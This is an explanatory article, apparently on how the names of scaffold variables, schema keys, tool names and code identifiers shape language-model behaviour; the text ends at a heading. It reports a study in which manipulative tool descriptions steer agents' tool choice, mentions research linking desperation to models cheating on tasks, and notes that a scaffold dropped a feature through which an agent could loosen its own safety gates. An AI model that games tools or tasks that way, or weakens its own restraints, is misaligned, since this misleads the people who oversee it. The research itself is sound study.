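# How the Names of Scaffold Variables Affect Models and the People Who Read Them

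## What is a scaffold variable, and who reads its name?

A scaffold variable is a named quantity or piece of text that the software around a language model stores and may show to the model. It can be a count of recent failures, a remaining budget, a mood score or a whole file describing an agent's character. People read its name in source code, logs and papers, and the model reads it whenever the software includes it in the model's input. A programmer can call the same number "rejections" or "desperation" without changing how it is calculated, so the choice of name matters only through its effect on the people or model reading it.

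### How a number becomes text

A language model is a program trained on a vast body of writing to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. The text it receives is its context. The model has no information beyond its context and what training left in its internal numbers. It has no clock, no view of the disk and no record of yesterday's conversation. It can take the time of day into account only if something writes the time into the context.

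A scaffold is the software that assembles a model's input, runs its tools and stores its memory. A model that works through a scaffold on tasks with many steps is called an agent. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a train. The scaffold combines its standing instructions, some saved notes, a list of tools and the user's message into one text and sends it to the model. The model returns more text, which may be a request to run a search. The scaffold runs the search, records whether it worked, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. Between calls, it can update any variables its programmer has defined, such as the number of attempts so far, the money spent or the minutes since the user last wrote.

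Some scaffolds print a selection of these variables into a state block, a part of the input set aside for them. One line might read `rejections_last_5_cycles: 2`. This name is an operational label, which describes what the number measures. The programmer could instead have printed `fear: 2`, which uses an evocative label, a word for a mental state, or `var0: 2`, which uses a placeholder with no descriptive content. The model receives the number and its name together as tokens, so the name brings whatever associations it had in the training text.

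A scaffold variable's name could plausibly affect a model's behaviour. A rename test checks this directly by changing only the name and keeping the values and the program the same. If the model's behaviour then changes by more than it varies between repeated runs with the same name, the renaming caused the change.

### Names the model sees and names it does not

Many names never reach the model. A programmer may write `mood_decay_rate` in the source code and print only the resulting score, or print nothing and use the value to decide how often the agent runs. A code-only name like this can mislead a colleague or a journalist, but it cannot affect the model, because the program runs the same way whatever the variable is called. A model-visible name, which the scaffold prints into the context, can affect both the model and the people who read it.

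Details of the code that assembles the input determine which kind a given name is, and a user may easily guess wrong. For example, two agent frameworks both keep a description of the agent's character in a file named SOUL.md. One is OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Discord to an AI agent. The other is Hermes Agent, a comparable framework from the AI company Nous Research.

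According to Nous Research's *Prompt Assembly*, the loader in Hermes opens SOUL.md, scans it for suspicious content, shortens it if necessary and returns the text without the file name. That text becomes the start of the model's input. Hermes also adds AGENTS.md, a file of working rules for a software project, but puts it under a heading that includes its file name. On this account, a developer who renamed SOUL.md to STYLE.md and changed the loader to match would send the model the same identity text as before.

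OpenClaw's version makes the name part of the message. The heading of its *SOUL.md template* gives the file name followed by "Who You Are", and the text below tells the model that it is "becoming someone". Near the end, the template instructs the model to tell the user about any change to the file, because "it's your soul, and they should know". Renaming the file on disk would do little, because the word "soul" also appears in the text, with wording that invites the model to take it literally.

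A model can also get a variable's name without its contents. OpenClaw's *System prompt* lists SOUL.md, IDENTITY.md, HEARTBEAT.md and several other files that the scaffold injects into the context on every turn, with some exceptions. According to a later version of *System prompt*, when OpenClaw runs on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the scaffold no longer pastes in HEARTBEAT.md and sends only a note pointing to the file. Helper agents that the main agent starts receive AGENTS.md and TOOLS.md but never SOUL.md.

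Names that appear only in a scaffold's code can also reach the model. OpenClaw's prompt includes the location of OpenClaw's source code and instructs the model to inspect it where the documentation is incomplete or out of date. An agent that does so reads variable names that their author may have thought of as private. An agent with a tool for searching logs can also find such names there.

Anyone who wants to know which names a model sees therefore has to read the assembled text. Nous Research keeps rendered copies of the full default input alongside the source code and has reviewers approve changes to them, because a one-line code change can rewrite the prompt in ways the code diff doesn't show. OpenClaw keeps similar snapshots for some of its configurations and has a command that lists how much each injected file adds to the prompt.

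### Souls, heartbeats and moods

The contents of these files are often plainer than their names. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* recommends filling SOUL.md with tone, opinions, brevity, humour, boundaries and a default level of bluntness, and advises against a life story. That is close to a magazine's style guide. NVIDIA's *Workspace Files* describes IDENTITY.md in one line as holding the agent's name, "creature type", emoji and self-presentation. NVIDIA, the chip maker, adopted these file names along with OpenClaw's software, so the names now reach people who had no part in choosing them.

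Users do draw conclusions from the names. Nous Research's *Which File Does What?* opens with the questions it answers, including which file is the agent's brain and why an agent still does not know the user's name after the user has edited SOUL.md. SOUL.md and the user profile are separate systems, and no information passes between them. MEMORY.md causes a similar confusion because "memory" suggests something that updates as events happen. The scaffold copies the file into the input only once, at the start of a session, so a note that the agent saves halfway through does not appear there until the next session.

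Engineers have long used "heartbeat" for a regular signal showing that a machine is still running, and most of them no longer notice the bodily metaphor. In agent frameworks it means a timer. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, an introduction by a research group at Northeastern University, describes heartbeats as periodic wake-up calls that let the agent check email or do maintenance when nobody is talking to it. According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat (Gateway)* (2026), the scaffold by default sends the model a message every 30 minutes, starting with an instruction to read HEARTBEAT.md. If nothing needs attention, the model replies HEARTBEAT_OK, so it writes the word as well as reading it.

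OpenClaw suggests tracking these checks in a file called `heartbeat-state.json`. Its main field has a more literal name, `lastChecks`, and holds a timestamp each for email, calendar and weather. Hermes has a heartbeat command too, but Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* describes it as sending a prompt the user chooses, such as a request to check a deployment, as an ordinary user message. The word "heartbeat" may therefore appear only in the command the user types, not in the message the model receives.

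Numeric moods are at the far end of the range. Designers of conversational agents store them partly to keep an agent's tone steady from one reply to the next. In *Emotional Plants*, Vekić, Salah and Akdag fitted living plants with sensors, gave each an affective profile and used a language model to give it a voice, so that the plant could report an "internal affective state". A file like SOUL.md contains sentences that the model can read, but a mood score gives it only one word and one number, so nearly all of the meaning has to come from the word.

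### Springdrift's desperation score

The best-documented case of such a score comes from Brady (2026), in *Springdrift*. Springdrift is a scaffold for agents that run for weeks, and its state block, which Brady calls the sensorium, goes into the model's input at the start of every cycle (one pass from an incoming message to a finished reply). The block gives the time, overdue jobs, the state of helper agents and a summary of recent performance under fairly plain names, such as success rate and recent failures. When the assembled text grows too long the scaffold trims other parts and leaves this one alone. The block also contains a line like this:

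`desperation 34% · calm 61% · confidence 58% · frustration 22% · pressure 31%`

After each cycle, ordinary code computes these figures from counts of what happened, with no language model involved. Several of the counts come from safety gates. These filters examine incoming messages, tool calls and finished replies, and can accept each one, send it back for changes or reject it.

| Score (0–100) | How the code computes it |
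|---|---|
| Desperation | Adds 20, 40 or 60 for retries of the same failing tool; 15 or 30 for gate rejections; 10 for each consecutive cycle with a failure, up to five; 40 × the share of tool calls that failed; and 30, 55 or 80 for finished replies that the output gate rejected |
| Calm | Moves 15% of the way each cycle towards a target of 85, less 15 per failed tool call and 20 per gate rejection, with a further deduction for failed helper agents |
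| Confidence | 40 × the hit rate when searching for similar past cases, plus 40 × the recent success rate, plus 20 × the tool success rate |
| Frustration | 50 × the tool failure rate, plus 15 for each item a gate sent back, plus 30 × the failure rate of helper agents, plus 20 × a measure of budget used |
| Pressure | 45% desperation, 25% frustration, 15% inverted confidence (100 minus the score), 15% inverted calm |

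Under these formulas, minor events can produce strong words. For example, an agent with a clean record might make ten tool calls, of which two fail, both of them searches. If the terms simply add, desperation gets 20 points for the retried tool, 8 for the failure rate and 10 for a cycle with a failure in it. The next state block would read "desperation 38%", higher than in Brady's example line. That number is a total of points, although the percent sign suggests a share of some maximum state of desperation. The largest contributions in the formula add up to 260, but the scale stops at 100.

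Calm behaves differently because it is a moving average, so a high score means that the past several cycles contained few failures. One failed tool call lowers the target from 85 to 70, but the score itself falls only from 85 to about 83. It would take roughly seven cycles in a row, each with one failed call and one rejection, to bring the score down to the 61 in the example line.

We can also use the weights to check the example line. Pressure should be 0.45 × 34 + 0.25 × 22 + 0.15 × (100 − 58) + 0.15 × (100 − 61), or about 33, but the line shows 31. Rounding the four inputs could change the result by at most half a point, so it doesn't explain the gap. Perhaps the line is only an illustration, or comes from an earlier version of the formula. A two-point difference hardly matters in practice, but neither the model nor a person reading the log could have caught it from the word "pressure".

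The scores are calculated in the source code from counts with operational names such as `tool_calls_failed`, `same_tool_retries` and `output_gate_rejections`, while the affect line in the state block uses the scores' five evocative names. A programmer reading the code therefore sees what each number measures, while the model reading the affect line sees what it is supposed to resemble. Brady intended the resemblance, citing research on emotion representations inside models that linked desperation to cheating on tasks. The scores were meant to help an outside observer watch for the behavior that goes with such a state.

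The scores do not adjust any control in the scaffold or switch the agent to a different model. An earlier design let them change the thresholds of the safety gates, but Brady removed that feature because an agent under pressure could have loosened its own restraints. "Desperation 80%" could therefore alter what the agent does only through the model's reading of it, which makes Springdrift unusually well suited to studying the effect of a name.

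But other text in the context supports the emotional reading. The agent's character specification includes equanimity as a virtue and the commitment "When noticing elevated pressure, choose from principle rather than from pressure." Brady also gives the agent seven possible responses to high readings, drawn largely from Stoic philosophy, including reducing the scope of the task, asking the operator for help and doing nothing. If the word "pressure" were replaced only in the state block, these passages would still refer to a pressure that the block no longer mentioned.

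On 5 April 2026 the output gate rejected every reply, including one-word acknowledgements, because a programming error had miscalibrated it. Over two consecutive cycles the desperation score rose from 0 to 80%, while calm stayed at 83%. Pressure reached 50%, with desperation alone contributing 36 points. Brady interprets high desperation with steady calm as a sign of a sudden system fault rather than a slow decline in the agent's work, and this interpretation fits the formulas. In its log entry, the agent blamed drift in the gate's thresholds and described the rejected replies as coherent. The operator found and fixed the error.

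The 80% therefore mostly reflected a broken filter. A person who saw `output_gate_rejections` in a log would look at the gate first, but might start with the agent if the variable were called "desperation". The log entry suggests that the evocative label did not stop the model from diagnosing the problem correctly in this instance. It cannot show whether the label helped, did harm or made no difference, because nobody ran the same episode under another name.

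Elsewhere in the paper, Brady reports that the scores indicated calm during a cascade of rejections that blocked all output for several hours. This happened because the formulas did not yet count decisions by the output gate. Brady later added that signal, and it is now the heaviest term in the desperation score. The paper does not date the cascade, and it is unclear how it fits with the reading of 80% on 5 April. The label "desperation" referred to different measurements before and after the correction, and nothing in the state block would have shown the model that the measurement had changed.

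Brady acknowledges the approach's limits. Springdrift infers the scores from behaviour because it has no access to the model's internal numbers, and Brady makes no claim about what, if anything, the model experiences. If some internal pressure leaves no trace in failed calls or rejected work, the readings stay low, even though this is when they would matter most. The evidence comes from one copy of the system, which one operator ran for 23 days, and Brady did no ablation, a comparison that removes one component to see what changes. The deployment therefore cannot show that printing the scores improved the agent's conduct, let alone that their names did.

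A comparison could test what would change if the variable were named "recent_rejections", and it would not need much new code. The scaffold could compute the same number from the same counts and print it in the same place, with the passages about equanimity and pressure reworded to match.

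## How does the name of a field or tool change what the model writes?

Some of the most direct rename tests use plainer labels than "desperation", changing the name of a field the model fills in or a tool it can call. Most of these tasks have right and wrong outcomes, so researchers can count how often a new name changes the result.

### Why a guaranteed format does not make names neutral

A model predicts each token from a context that includes what it has just written. Suppose a program asks for a reply in JSON, a standard format that stores data as pairs of names and values, and the model writes `{"answer": 42}`. The model writes the schema key, which is the name of the field, before the number, so the word "answer" is part of the context when it predicts the number. A key such as "lower_bound" would have given the possible numbers different probabilities, because different numbers tend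 to follow those words in the training text.

Many applications enforce the format through constrained decoding, in which software blocks every next token that would break it. OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* promises replies that always follow the developer's schema, with no missing required keys and no values from outside a fixed list. Le (2026), in *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding*, writes the procedure as a formula:

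`q(v) = p(v) / Z` if the schema permits token v, and `q(v) = 0` otherwise

Here p(v) is the model's own probability for token v, q(v) is the probability after blocking, and Z is the sum of p over all permitted tokens. Where the schema requires a particular key, the software forces the model to write it, even if the model would almost never have done so otherwise. The key then enters the context like any other text. Inside a text value, the schema permits nearly every token, so Z is close to 1 and the model writes much as it would without blocking.

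A number field permits far fewer tokens, but dividing by Z doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of any two permitted tokens. If the field's name made a 7 twice as likely as a 3, the 7 is still twice as likely after blocking. Blocking therefore prevents malformed replies but doesn't remove the name's influence on well-formed ones.

Blocking can still distort a longer reply, because each forced choice changes the context for the next. Le derives a condition under which a helpful key remains helpful despite this distortion. Let A be the gain in expected accuracy from the better key when the model writes the value freely. Let D₁ and D₀ be the Kullback–Leibler divergences that measure how far blocking shifts the model's output under the better key and the neutral key, respectively. The better key keeps its advantage if A > √(D₁/2) + √(D₀/2). If both divergences are 0.02, for example,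 the condition holds when A is more than 20 percentage points. A smaller gain may also survive, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Le did not measure the divergences, so the formula shows how a gain could survive but does not predict any particular result.

### One instruction in four arrangements

Le's experiment tested seven open models, with roughly 1 to 14 billion parameters, on GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, and Math500, a harder set of math problems. Every reply had a reasoning field followed by an answer field. The key for the reasoning field was either the neutral `steps` or "Solve the problem step by step, showing all reasoning and intermediate steps".

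The schema appears both in the prompt, which describes the reply to the model, and in the decoder, which enforces it. Le could therefore put the long wording in neither place, only in the enforced key, only in the prompt, or in both. The models, problems and decoding software stayed the same, and each model always generated its most probable token. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K.

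| Model | Neither | Key only | Prompt only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.06 | 79.38 | 77.63 | 73.09 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.27 | 89.08 | 84.15 | 88.10 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 87.57 | 89.76 | 88.93 | 91.13 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.38 | 69.83 | 77.03 | 76.72 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.40 | 15.39 | 13.65 | 23.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60.50 | 48.45 | 63.46 | 68.46 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.53 | 76.35 | 82.18 | 82.79 |

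Le defines the key effect as "key only" minus "neither", and the prompt effect as "prompt only" minus "neither". The interaction is "both" minus "prompt only" minus "key only" plus "neither", which is zero if the two effects add up. For Qwen2.5-7B the key effect was +7.81 points, the prompt effect +2.88 and the interaction −3.87, so putting the instruction in the prompt as well as the key gave no further gain over the key alone. For Llama-3.2-3B the key effect was −12.05 and the interaction +17.06. All seven key effects on GSM8K, five gains and two losses, had 95% confidence intervals that excluded zero.

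The losses may come from a mismatch in the key-only arrangement, where the prompt describes a field called `steps` but the decoder forces a different, much longer name. Llama-3.2-3B lost 12 points in that arrangement but gained 8 when the prompt and the key matched. A programmer who renames a field would normally change it everywhere, so the comparison between "neither" and "both" is closer to an ordinary rename. Six of the seven models did better under "both", by 3 to 14 points, and Qwen2.5-3B did 2 points worse.

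The evidence from Math500 is weaker. Five of its seven key effects were indistinguishable from zero, as were all seven prompt effects. The two clear key effects were losses of 4.2 points for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B and 17.8 points for the DeepSeek model, which had gained 6.4 points from the same key on GSM8K. With the long wording in both the key and the prompt, the DeepSeek model scored 47.4%, up from 41.8% with the neutral key, so the mismatch may again have caused the loss.

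Le also ran everything three more times with some randomness in the choice of tokens. Qwen2.5-7B's gain on GSM8K and Llama-3.2-3B's loss hardly changed, but the DeepSeek model's gain of 6.4 points became a loss of 13.4. Whether a key helps or hurts can therefore depend on a sampling setting as well as on the model.

The long key is a twelve-word instruction, which hardly anyone would use as a variable name. Le's results show that text used as a key can work as an instruction. They provide little evidence about the effect of replacing `steps` with another single word, since Le tested no other paraphrases. The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are small by current standards, so larger models could respond differently.

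*Bad Schemas could break your LLM Structured Outputs* (2024), a blog post from the structured-output library Instructor, reports that renaming one field from `final_choice` to `answer` raised accuracy on GSM8K from 4.5% to 95%. Worse arithmetic is unlikely to explain so large a difference. GSM8K problems offer no options to choose from, so the word "choice" may have led the model to put something other than the solution in the field.

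### Definitions and meaningless labels

A schema can also attach a description to each field. Lin (2026), in *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt*, measured how much these descriptions influence models compared with ordinary instructions. The models sorted 48 short workplace messages by the structure of their argument, for example a conclusion followed by a reason. The four categories had invented names (`tomil`, `varek`, `selmo` and `drava`), so the labels gave no clue to the answer. Lin tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic, four of them both with and without extended reasoning, for a total of ten configurations.

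Without definitions, nearly all the configurations scored close to the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-4.1 scored 46%, but in a run that Lin inspected it had used only two of the four labels, and its guesses happened to suit the test set. A model can therefore use placeholder labels unevenly even when they mean nothing. With definitions, GPT-5.5 scored 100% whether they were in the schema, the system prompt (the standing instructions) or the user's message. On this simple task, meaningless labels did not reduce a capable model's accuracy as long as they came with clear definitions.

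Moving the definitions from the schema to the system prompt raised GPT-4.1 from 77% to 90% and GPT-5.4 without reasoning from 80% to 91%, a difference of five or six of the 48 messages in each case. The other eight configurations changed by less than two points.

Larger differences appeared when the system prompt and the schema disagreed. Lin kept the correct definitions in the system prompt and shuffled those in the schema, so that each label had another category's definition. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 52.5% to 7%, far below chance, so it mostly followed the wrong definitions. GPT-5.5 fell from 100% to 73%, although placement hadn't affected it when the definitions agreed. GPT-4.1 lost only 3 points. In a scaffold, someone might update a variable's explanation in one place and leave an old version in another. A model that handles either version well on its own may still fail when it gets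 both.

Lin's largest improvements came from a structural change, adding a required field for free-text reasoning before the label. This raised accuracy by 15 to 24 points in the five tested configurations that had room to improve. GPT-4.1 went from 77% to 98% with the same definitions in the same place. The extra field put the model's written analysis in its context before it chose a label. This effect is separate from that of wording, because Lin did not vary the new field's name. Le had a reasoning field in every arrangement, so the differences in that experiment come from the wording and its position.

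Lin did not combine the reasoning field with definitions in the system prompt. The field may have helped models use the schema, or it may just have helped them think about the messages. Additional experiments with several fields at once found no reliable effect of placement, so the results may not apply to a state block with a dozen variables.

### Tool names, descriptions and list order

An agent that needs to send an email may have several suitable tools. It cannot see how they work, only each tool's name, description and parameters, which are the fields it must fill in to use the tool. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tests which of these affects the agent's choice. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a standard for connecting applications to tools from many developers.

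They gave five models requests for five tasks, such as checking the weather or placing an order. Each request came with two, three or five tools that could all do the job and differed in one respect. The researchers rotated the order of the tools and separated its influence with this model:

`Pr(tool i) = exp(β·xᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β·xⱼ + γⱼ)`

For a comparison of names, xᵢ is 1 if tool i has the more common name and 0 if it has the rarer one. β measures the preference for the common name, and γᵢ measures the advantage of position i in the list. If two tools are in equally favourable positions, having the common name multiplies a tool's odds of being chosen by exp(β).

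With three tools available, only 6 of the 29 tool-name effects were distinguishable from zero, and all six favoured the more common name. The largest was GPT-5.4 mini's preference for `send_email` over `send_gmail`, with a β of 1.98, or odds of about seven to one.

The models often chose a tool because of its position in the list. When the tools for creating a GitHub issue differed only in name, four of the five models picked the first one in 79% to 96% of trials, against 33% by chance. With two order-placing tools, all five models picked the first in at least 92% of trials. A weak preference for a name would be hard to detect alongside such a strong preference for the first tool.

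The paired names were also close in meaning, such as `place_order` and `create_order`, or `create_pull_request` and `create_pr`. The names of the servers that supplied the tools sometimes differed more, and 19 of their 29 effects were distinguishable from zero. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro preferred a weather tool from `weather-server` to one from `utility-server`, while GPT-5.4 mini leaned toward the one from `utility-server`.

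*Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang et al., 2025) found that descriptions can have much larger effects. The researchers offered models two copies of a tool, with the same parameters and names that differed only in the final digit, and edited the description of one copy. When the descriptions were identical, GPT-4.1 correctly used the tool listed first in 80.2% of cases and the one listed second in 13.6%, so the researchers ran every comparison in both orders.

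Adding one sentence that called the tool the most effective for its purpose and urged its use whenever possible led models to use the edited copy more than seven times as often as the original. Combining several edits, including a usage example and a claim that OpenAI trusted the tool, raised the ratio to about 12 to 1 for GPT-4.1 and 11 to 1 for Qwen2.5-7B. A plain statement that the function "is maintained" gave a ratio of 4.8 to 1 for GPT-4.1 but made almost no difference for Qwen2.5-7B.

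These edits are advertising, and some are direct commands, so a two-word name has little room for either. Li and colleagues used more ordinary descriptions that explained the parameters, which had weaker effects. These descriptions increased a tool's chances in 21 of 30 comparisons and never clearly reduced them. In the email task, however, a fuller description tended to help only when most of the competing tools lacked one.

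### When one word is enough

Li and colleagues found far stronger effects from some parameter names. They took two identical email tools and renamed the `to` parameter in one. Models chose the renamed tool in 35% to 51% of trials when the parameter was called `receiver`, not far from an even split, but in only 1% to 10% when it was called `recipient_id`. The word "receiver" never appeared in the users' requests, so matching vocabulary cannot explain why that name did better. `recipient_id` probably did worse because it suggests an account number, while the requests supplied an email address.

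A misleading field name could make an agent fail at its task. When a user asked to copy in a second person and only one tool had a `cc` field, all five models chose that tool every time. After the researchers renamed its `to` field to `recipient_id`, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the other trials, they chose the tool that could not copy anyone in. A model reading a program can check a misleading name against the code, but it cannot see a tool's code.

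Short field descriptions largely removed models' preference for a tool with `to` over one with `recipient_id`. Without descriptions, models chose the tool with `to` in 90% to 99% of trials. When both tools had the same descriptions for corresponding fields, they chose it in 50% to 60%. Vague names can also make models less likely to choose a tool. In a test without field descriptions, all five models favoured a weather tool whose parameter was `location` over one whose parameter was `input`.

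An accurate description does not always compensate for an unfamiliar name. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, gave models lists of up to ten tools in which only one was correct. In one condition they changed that tool's name and kept its description and parameters. `send_email` became `msg_dispatch`, for example, and `book_flight` became `trip_reservation`. The new names shared no content words with the old ones. Four recent models then made many more wrong selections, a count that includes calls to tools that were not on the list:

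| Model | Original name | New name | Original name, reworded description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.9% | 19.6% | 9.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 4.9% | 26.7% | 10.1% |
| GLM-5.2 | 5.6% | 25.6% | 11.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 8.6% | 31.4% | 14.6% |

The name mattered more than the wording of the description in this test. Qi and colleagues trace the errors to expectations from training. They gave six open models requests without a list of tools, asked which tool each model would call, and sampled ten answers per request. On average, each model's most common name for a request made up 61% to 78% of its answers. In a further test that changed both the name and description of the favoured tool, models made more errors on requests where their expectation had been stronger.

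These results are compatible with the weak tool-name effects that Li and colleagues found. In their experiment, every tool could do the job and the names were near-synonyms, so the model could choose by list order and still complete the task. In Qi and colleagues' experiment, only one tool was correct, and the model had to match the request to it despite its unexpected name.

A short name is therefore most likely to matter when the model has little other information, or when the name suggests a different kind of thing from what it labels. Changing "failures" to "errors" in a state block would probably matter less than moving the line or adding a sentence of explanation. Changing "desperation" to "recent_rejections" is a larger change, closer to replacing `to` with `recipient_id`, and Springdrift's affect line prints no definition next to the score. An effect there would not be surprising,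 but its size is hard to predict from these experiments because they measured correct answers and tool choices, and a mood score gives the model no field to fill in or tool to select.

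## When a name contradicts what the code does, which does the model follow?

A model reading a program can see both a name and what it refers to, unlike an agent choosing between tools. When the two conflict, models sometimes follow the code and sometimes the name. The name tends to have less influence when nearby code determines the answer.

### A sorting function called encrypt

Consider this short Python function:

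```python
def encrypt(message):
    key = list(message)
    for i in range(len(key)):
        for j in range(len(key) - 1 - i):
            if key[j] > key[j + 1]:
                key[j], key[j + 1] = key[j + 1], key[j]
    return key
```

The names in the code suggest that it encrypts a message with a secret key, but it only sorts a list. It compares neighbouring items and swaps any pair that is in the wrong order. Given [3, 1, 2], it swaps the 3 and the 1 to get [1, 3, 2], then swaps the 3 and the 2 and returns [1, 2, 3]. Encryption has to be reversible, but this code also returns [1, 2, 3] for [2, 3, 1], so nobody could recover the original message from the result.

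If a programmer changed every mention of `encrypt` to `sort_items` and every mention of `key` to `items`, the computer would still carry out the same steps. Programmers call this alpha-renaming, and it makes code the cleanest setting for testing how names affect a model. Replacing a word in ordinary prose can change the meaning and therefore the right answer, but researchers can run both versions of a program and check that they behave identically. If a model then describes one version as sorting and the other as encryption, the names caused the difference. Careful studies leave out programs that look up their own functions by name while running, because renaming can break them.

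### Answers that move towards the false name

Shen, Xi and colleagues (2026) built Face/Off, a set of rename tests that show models the same programs with the original names, similar names, placeholders such as `func0` and `var0`, or false names taken from another program chosen at random. In one task, the model decided whether a short description matched the code. Half the descriptions matched, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

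| Model | Original | Similar | Placeholder | False |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 78.27 | 71.46 | 67.61 | 57.16 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.96 | 91.77 | 87.56 | 70.61 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.52 | 86.58 | 85.26 | 73.08 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 88.26 | 84.65 | 79.73 | 67.89 |

Elsewhere the paper gives GPT-3.5-turbo's placeholder score as 71.46%, so its two middle figures may be swapped. Accuracy fell mostly because the models rejected correct descriptions. GPT-4o-mini accepted 77% of correct descriptions when the code had its original names and 39% when the names were false.

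False names also produced the lowest scores in the other three tasks, which were searching for code, summarising it and completing a partly written function. In the completion task, GPT-4o-mini's success rate fell from 88% to 73% with false names, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's fell from 86% to 57%. Placeholders did much less harm there, and DeepSeek-Coder-V2's rate rose slightly, to 89%.

A model may score lower with false names because it follows them or only because it lacks the useful ones. To separate these explanations, Shen and colleagues had models choose between the correct description and that of the program that had supplied the false names, so every mistake was a choice of the false names' meaning. GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 98.98% of the time with both the original names and placeholders, but only 76.11% of the time with false names. Llama 3 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 were also barely affected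 by placeholders, but fell to 73.27% and 78.66% with false names. These three models could tell what the code did without helpful names, yet false names misled them on about a fifth to a quarter of the programs. GPT-3.5-turbo fell from 92.84% with the original names to 52.39% with false ones, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

In one completion task, the function was meant to calculate the average distance of a list's numbers from their mean, and its first line already computed the mean. After the researchers renamed the function `even_odd_count`, GPT-3.5-turbo completed it with code that counted the even and odd numbers and returned the difference.

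Warnings and training reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. The researchers told models that the names might have been altered and had them substitute placeholders before summarising the code. Several scores improved, but none reached those for code with the original names. The researchers also trained smaller models on code with placeholders. This raised the score of one of these models, CodeT5, from 11.7 to 15.0 on code with false names, as measured by word overlap with human summaries, but lowered it from 22.6 to 20.9 on code with the original names.

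The effect nearly vanished in a task where models had to identify a variable's type, such as a number or a list. The researchers selected 317 variables whose type was clear from the surrounding code, such as a variable set to an empty list. Renaming only the variable being tested changed accuracy by between −3.2 and +2.2 points, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

Face/Off tested only models from 2024 or earlier, so its percentages are weak evidence of how often a current model would make these mistakes.

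### Conflicts nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found a similar error in the wild. They had an AI agent search model responses, mostly to real user prompts, for surprising behaviour, then edit the prompts to find the cause. One user had asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script containing this function:

```javascript
function randomNum(max, min) {
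  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`randomNum(10, 2)` picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2, so it returns 2 to 11. Its parameter names, `min` and `max`, suggest that the result lies between the two arguments. Gemma gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 answers with these names, but in only 1 of 30 when the parameters were called `a` and `b`. The names `upper` and `lower` also triggered the error, while `multiplier` and `offset`, which describe what the numbers do, suppressed it. Extended reasoning, which Gemma did not use, might have led it to work through the arithmetic.

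A conflict can also arise when someone changes the code and leaves the name alone. Abdelsalam, Peitek and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts*, tested both kinds of conflict with 45 short Python functions. In one version they changed a word in a name or comment, such as "even" to "odd", and in another they changed only the code, such as a 0 to a 1. Four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters then predicted what each function would return.

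Both kinds of conflict reduced accuracy, by an average of 39.7 percentage points. For one combination of model and conflict, 49% of the answers matched the misleading words. These figures probably overstate the general risk, because the researchers kept only conflicts that affected at least one of the four models. For every model, changing the code reduced accuracy at least as much as changing the words. Brady made this kind of code change in Springdrift by adding a term to the formula for its "desperation" score without renaming the score.

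### Placeholders cost accuracy too

Replacing names with meaningless placeholders avoids the risk of false names, but it often reduces accuracy, even when a model only has to work through the code. Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, asked four models to predict the output of fairly complex programs from two collections. Placeholders such as `var1` lowered accuracy in seven of the eight combinations of model and collection, by 0.7 to 14.9 points. GPT-4o's accuracy, for example, fell from 76.6% to 70.2% on one collection and from 82.9% to 75.5% on the other.

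Models did better with misleading names than with placeholders in four of the eight combinations and worse in the other four. One collection contained only 37 programs, so some of these differences may be noise. Still, the results do not support the claim that a false name is always worse than a placeholder.

Names also show what a program is for, which may not be clear from its individual steps. GPT-4o recognised a Minesweeper game from the original names in its code. Without those names, it described the grid updates line by line and never mentioned Minesweeper.

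Part of the loss may come from disrupted recall. Models are trained on many public programs, and a familiar name may help them recall an answer from training. Le, Pham and colleagues tested this by giving the programs new inputs. In one collection, Llama 4 Maverick returned the answer to the old input in nine cases with the original names and in three with misleading names.

Newer coding agents show a similar mixture of effects. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, used 500 real bug reports from public Python projects. Their software consistently replaced each project's own names with plausible alternatives before the agent saw them, so that `QuerySet` became `LedgerSuite`, and translated the agent's commands back. The agents fixed fewer bugs and took more steps:

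| Model | Bugs fixed, original names | Bugs fixed, new names | Increase in actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 37.2% | 63% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 40.4% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% | 112% |

Chen and colleagues then gave GPT-5.4-mini 110 tasks created after its release, and also reworded the bug reports and rearranged or rewrote some of the code. The agent fixed 17.27% of the bugs (about 19) both with and without these changes, although it took 8% more actions with them. This suggests that much of the loss on the older bugs came from the agent no longer recognising well-known projects. With so few bugs fixed, however, the test could have missed a modest effect of the names themselves.

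A programmer's own state variable usually has no public history for the model to recall, so the part of the loss that comes from recall should not carry over to scaffolds, but the loss of information about purpose could.

### A correct comment beside a wrong name

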